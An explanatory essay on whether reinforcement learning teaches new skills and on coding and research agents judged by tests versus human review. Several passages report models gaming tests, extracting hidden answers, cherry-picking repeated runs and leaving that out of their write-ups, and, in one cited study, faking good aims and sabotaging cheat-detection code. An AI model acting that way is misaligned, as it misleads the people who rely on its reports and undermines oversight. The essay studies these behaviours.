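In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked what a model must learn before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. They invented thousands of biographies and wrote questions that required both facts learned in training and facts in a text supplied with the question. For example, the text might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner is and what he does.

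The researchers first trained one model, by imitation, to answer questions that needed only memory or only the text. They trained another directly on questions that needed both. The second model answered 90% of familiar kinds of question correctly, but only 18% of questions that used a type of relationship absent from its training questions. The first model initially scored lower on familiar questions that needed both, but it improved far more when the researchers then rewarded both models for correct answers to such questions.

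After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned the parts separately was still well ahead of its earlier version at 512 attempts. The model trained directly on combined questions had lost its lead over its earlier version by 32 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' own measure, the same kind of training therefore expanded the first model's abilities but only sharpened the second's.

Knowing just one of the parts was not enough. A good starting score was not enough either, since models that began at the same level but had learned only from combined questions gained little. Reinforcement learning also changed the kind of mistake the first model made. Before it, 86% of the model's persistent errors came from misusing the supplied text, usually early in its reasoning. Afterwards, 70% came from failing to recall a fact, usually near the end. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement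 learning can create skills or amplify them, depending on what the model has already learned.

### Why the parts must also meet

Wang and colleagues had improved performance on chains by rewarding only single steps. Kong, Liu and colleagues found in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (June 2026) that this works much less well when a model has to learn how different parts connect. Their tasks combined 24 functions that change a string of letters with rules for which earlier results to pass to the next function.

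Researchers first trained a model to imitate solutions that combined three functions. They then gave one copy reinforcement learning on single functions and another the same amount on combinations of three, and tested both on unfamiliar combinations of four.

| Training | Correct on unfamiliar four-function tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards for single functions | 14.8% |
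| Imitation, then rewards for three-function tasks | 42.6% |

Practice at combining the parts helped almost four times as much as making the parts more reliable. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from reinforcement learning. Putting them back inside combined tasks restored much of the lost performance on longer combinations, while putting them back as isolated exercises did little.

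The results probably differ from Wang and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Their chains repeat the same operation, so a model that can do one step reliably has little else to learn. In Kong and colleagues' tasks, the model also has to choose which earlier results to use and pass them to a different function.

Kong's team also found that the model needs to learn the individual functions before reinforcement learning. When the imitation stage left out four functions, the model reached 36% on unfamiliar three-function combinations after reinforcement learning, compared with 55% when it had seen them all. Unlike Cheng's team, they got better results when the model first imitated combined solutions than when it imitated single functions. The difference may be due to how much the combinations in the two training stages overlapped. Kong's models generalised best when the combinations used for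 reinforcement learning were different from those used for imitation, and worst when the model had already imitated all of them. Cheng's team drew both sets of combined questions from the same pool, so their model may have had little new to learn in the second stage.

Some evidence suggests that combining problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. Xu and colleagues joined existing problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. A model with four billion parameters averaged 16.6% on four sets of competition problems after training on the originals, and 18.8% after training on the same number of joined problems. When it trained on single problems, then pairs, then groups of three, it reached 26.3%.

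The joined problems were also harder, and the researchers designed them partly because the model had stopped learning from problems it always solved. The improvement may therefore come from training on problems of more suitable difficulty as well as from practice in combining steps. The last result also involved extra training stages, so it does not show the effect of the ordering alone.

### One outcome and three abilities

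A single outcome can also train abilities that a designer has separated in advance. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a library of written strategies for household tasks in a text-based simulation. For each task, the model searched the library and chose a strategy, attempted the task, and then wrote a new strategy based on what had happened. The simulation returned 1 for success and 0 for failure.

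The training program turned this one result into different rewards. Carrying out the task earned the result itself. Choosing a strategy earned more if the model ranked the available strategies in line with their past success, which the program tracked as a running average. Writing a strategy earned

result − running average of the best strategy found

If the best available strategy averaged 0.8, success earned only 0.2, because the library already covered the task well. If the best strategy averaged 0.3, success earned 0.7. Failure earned a negative reward in either case. The model therefore had more reason to write strategies for tasks the library covered badly.

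The trained agent succeeded in 97.5% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for a model trained with GRPO but without a library. Its success rate fell to 90.2% without the separate rewards for choosing and writing strategies. The agent first became good at choosing strategies, and later improved at using and writing them.

Shi and colleagues see this as three abilities developing together. But they calculated all three progress measures from task results, so the measures would tend to rise together anyway. Performance fell without the extra rewards, which is better evidence that the abilities depend on one another. The agent learned all three from one success metric, but its designers had defined the abilities and decided how to divide the credit among them.

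### What counts as a new skill

Much of the dispute depends on how often a model must succeed before it counts as able to do something. Yue and colleagues count a base model as able to solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. They accept that some limit is necessary, because a program that chose words at random would eventually write every correct solution. Wang and colleagues count a model as gaining an ability when it goes from no successes in 128 attempts to succeeding at least one time in eight.

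The two definitions of "new" can lead to different conclusions from the same measurements. A model that solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue's team would probably say that the base model could already solve the problem if they allowed it 1,024 attempts. Wang's team would probably say that it could not, and that raising its success rate to 17% through training gave it a new ability.

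Shepherd's account of skill supports Wang's side because it requires a success rate that is high enough by the standards of the domain. Someone who solves a problem once in 400 attempts is not skilled at it, and going from there to 17% is a large gain in height. But what Yue's team found also matters under this account, because a model that loses its rare solutions may lose some breadth or depth. In practice, one success in 400 may be useful if a program can test every attempt, but otherwise the user has to recognise the right answer among 399 wrong ones.

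Changing the definition does not resolve every disagreement. At the same large number of attempts, reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems that models solved in Yue's experiments and increased it in Cheng's. The newest evidence suggests both results hold under the conditions tested. In June 2026, Cai and colleagues trained five models on mathematics problems in the usual way and found that pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 points, much as Yue's results would suggest.

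They then added a small amount of teaching over three rounds. In each round, the model imitated solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts, then trained on rewards for problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. This shows how a few successful examples can make problems useful for training when a model would otherwise never earn a reward for them. Rewards alone might not have produced the gain, because a teacher supplied some of the missing methods.

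The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary training on existing mathematics problems mainly sharpens skills a model already has, at least in the small and medium-sized models that these researchers tested. It also suggests that rewards can build new combinations of skills when a model already has the parts, practises combining them and sometimes succeeds. Pretrained models have already seen many mathematical steps combined in worked solutions, which may be why reinforcement learning mostly makes them more reliable at mathematics. The invented biographies and string functions left more combinations to learn. Testing this explanation on real mathematics would require training models on joined problems and then comparing their results over many attempts at each problem, because the average scores that Xu's team used cannot distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one.

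## Coding and research agents: passing tests and doing the work

In a mathematics competition, a correct final answer is nearly all that anyone wants from a model. Programmers can check software automatically too, by writing tests that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. But code can pass all its tests and still need a lot of work before anyone can use it.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes asking an agent to write a function that extracts a section of a text and counts each emoji as one character, although a computer may store it as several. In one test, the input is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the function passes if it returns the second emoji, the pizza, even if its code is hard to read and has no documentation.

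This narrowness also makes tests convenient for training. Once someone has written them, a computer can run them quickly and repeatedly without a person reviewing the code. A training program can reward every solution that passes, much as it rewards correct answers in mathematics. METR suspected that such training would make models better at work that a program can grade than at other work.

OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can also be too strict for a benchmark. Programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail.

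### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simple set of tools, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to merge into the project, had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each task. The agent could not see the tests for these tasks, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed one solution for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

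| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests for the code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as verbose or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in passing solutions as in failing ones. Only four solutions passed, so this is slight evidence, but it suggests that passing was a poor guide to whether the agent met the other goals. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

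Each of these problems may be easy to fix, but a solution has to avoid all of them. If an agent meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. An agent can therefore be fairly good at every part of the work and still produce little that is ready to use. Both also have stricter standards than most software projects, since hundreds of people contribute to them.

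A larger study by METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted would therefore score 50%.

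Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected solutions were merely badly written, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem.

Models with nearly the same test score could differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. A newer model could also improve without having many more solutions accepted. Claude 4 Opus had few more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in style, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests.

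METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Later models have improved, but they still fall short of good programmers when the standard includes quality. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "tasteful solve rate" of 45.0% for Claude Fable 5, 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on tasks in which an agent designs and builds software. Hyrax (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 13.4%, on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition with criteria written by maintainers. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work,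 and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Passing without solving the problem

An agent can also pass tests by cheating, as some cars in the Tartu simulator avoided a penalty by driving around the end of a stop line. Suppose that a model solves a hard problem honestly in 5% of attempts and finds a trick that satisfies the tests in 40%. Both earn the same reward, so training reinforces the trick eight times as often. (The figures are invented.)

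METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Cheating was common enough that METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

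How often models cheat depends on the task as well as the model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning research tasks and had another model check every run for cheating. The checker flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful instructions and to tasks that left few opportunities to cheat. A good record on a test may not carry over to ordinary work, because models increasingly recognise tests. Snorkel AI found signs that the model knew it was in a benchmark in three times as many runs with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8.

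Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to have good aims, though the training rewarded neither. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

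After ordinary safety training in conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks also worked. It still cheated, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The likely explanation is that cheating teaches a model to act like a dishonest character only if the cheating is against instructions. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they would work, so the study is stronger evidence that this behaviour can arise than of how often it does.

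### A new method and a search for better experiments

There are no tests, even imperfect ones, for much of what matters in research, such as whether a question is worth asking. Two evaluations from October 2026 still tried to measure how well models do research, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a language-model training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

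GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reported better results because they had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best. If the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. Both models showed in their working that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

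The models were held back by more than a lack of ideas. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, but its write-up did not mention this.

TasteVal gave a much more favourable result. In each task, the model under test described experiments in words and interpreted their results, while another model, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions. The measure was efficiency:

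compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The multiplier is the best expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

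### How task design can explain the difference

Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, since Opus 5.5 is newer than the two Epoch AI tested. The division of labour in TasteVal explains little, because Opus 4.8's multiplier was nearly the same when it did everything itself (0.80) as when it only designed the experiments (0.84).

What each evaluation counted as success probably matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. Many combined known techniques and some modified them, but none contained an invented component. The human submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined known techniques. An expert can therefore do well on TasteVal without inventing anything, whereas Owen and Bye asked for an invention. They also compared the models with a method that other researchers had published because it worked. Most human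 attempts to invent a method fail too, so reaching 15% of a published success does not mean that a model performs at 15% of an average researcher's level.

TasteVal also rewards speed, and its multiplier does not rise when a model beats the expert's final result by a wider margin. Measured separately by the quality of their final results relative to the expert's, models' performance doubled only every 14.6 months, and this growth did not speed up after December 2025. The speed at which models match experts' results is improving much faster than the quality of the models' final results.

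The models' performance may also depend on clear feedback. TasteVal's tasks have a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model could not see how its work would be scored, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, chance could account for either drop, and the experts had never attempted the harder versions. If the models do depend on clear scores, they would be less useful for research in which nobody has yet worked out what to measure.

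Both evaluations exposed a weakness in how models handle variation between runs. The strongest human researchers in TasteVal measured this variation first and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. In Epoch AI's task, similar variation meant the models could make a useless method look good.

Neither evaluation asked the models to choose a research question, and other evidence suggests they are worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's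 published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 research tasks in which they had to devise their own measures of success.

### A widening gap or a delay

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work is growing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports part of this view with two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

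These studies show a gap but provide less evidence that it is growing. In METR's comparison, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In TasteVal, hiding the score reduced the efficiency of the older and newer models by about the same proportion. Both results are compatible with performance on open-ended work improving at a similar rate from a lower starting point.

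Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, raised a different concern the same month, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. If he is right, more capable models could become better at appearing to help. The inflated research reports fit this concern better than a simple lack of skill, because the models could identify their repeated runs as misleading. TasteVal's low cheating rates show that this isn't inevitable, at least when designers have closed most loopholes.

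Large projects are the best evidence that coding agents can do more than pass tests. Jarred Sumner reported in July 2026 that one engineer supervising Claude had translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days. That requires consistency across the whole program, which passing a few isolated tests does not. But a translation is unusually easy to check against the original program, and the engineer could catch problems that the tests missed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned another claim about a large project in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and stressed the importance of independent evaluation.

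Programmers' own choices also suggest that agents are useful. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software development by having programmers do some tasks without it. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) adds that AI systems now write tests and check code, and concludes that they can automate a major part of AI research. It also cites METR's estimates that the longest tasks models could complete with 50% reliability took humans about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in 2026.

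An agent whose code needs half an hour of repair can still save its user most of a day, so the programmers' enthusiasm is consistent with the maintainers' rejections. Both fit an agent that has considerable skill at writing working code but less competence across the other goals of software development. A skilled person can make up for this by reviewing the work. Review is harder in research, where checking whether a result is real may take as long as producing it.

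### Rewarding quality directly

If tests leave out part of the work, designers can try to score that part too, which is fairly simple when it is a quantity. For example, if a test requires a program to run twice as fast, a program that runs 2.1 times as fast gets the same result as one that runs 21 times as fast. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) proposes a graded score based on the logarithm of such ratios, so that each doubling counts equally within set limits. When Hu reran one benchmark, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantities that its tests did not score.

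Readability and documentation have no such natural scale, so designers use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A coding rubric might give 60% of the score for passing the tests and 10% each for documentation, new tests, formatting and clear structure. Training on this score rewards improvement in all five. But a change with no documentation can still score 90%, even if a maintainer would reject it. And if the rubric only checks that documentation exists, a few empty sentences score as high as a useful explanation.

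Such rewards have had mixed results outside software. The reward for predicted human preferences may have helped DeepSeek-R1 with open-ended requests, but DeepSeek used it only briefly because of the risk of reward hacking. The medical checklist had a similar weakness, since it gave a reminder to drink water the same credit as an urgent clinical decision. Rewarding more aims can widen competence, but it also gives a model more criteria to satisfy superficially.

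Better criteria take a long time to write. Hyrax reports that the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, criteria for 1,000 training tasks would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. Language models can judge work with much less human effort, and METR thinks the gap between tests and human review may be temporary if their judgements provide a useful reward for messier tasks. So far, they are unreliable on tasks without clear answers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on its AI reviewer alone. A judge that agreed with experts as often as Fable 5 did about research proposals would prefer the wrong one of two proposals 40% of the time, and a model trained on its judgements would also learn its mistakes.
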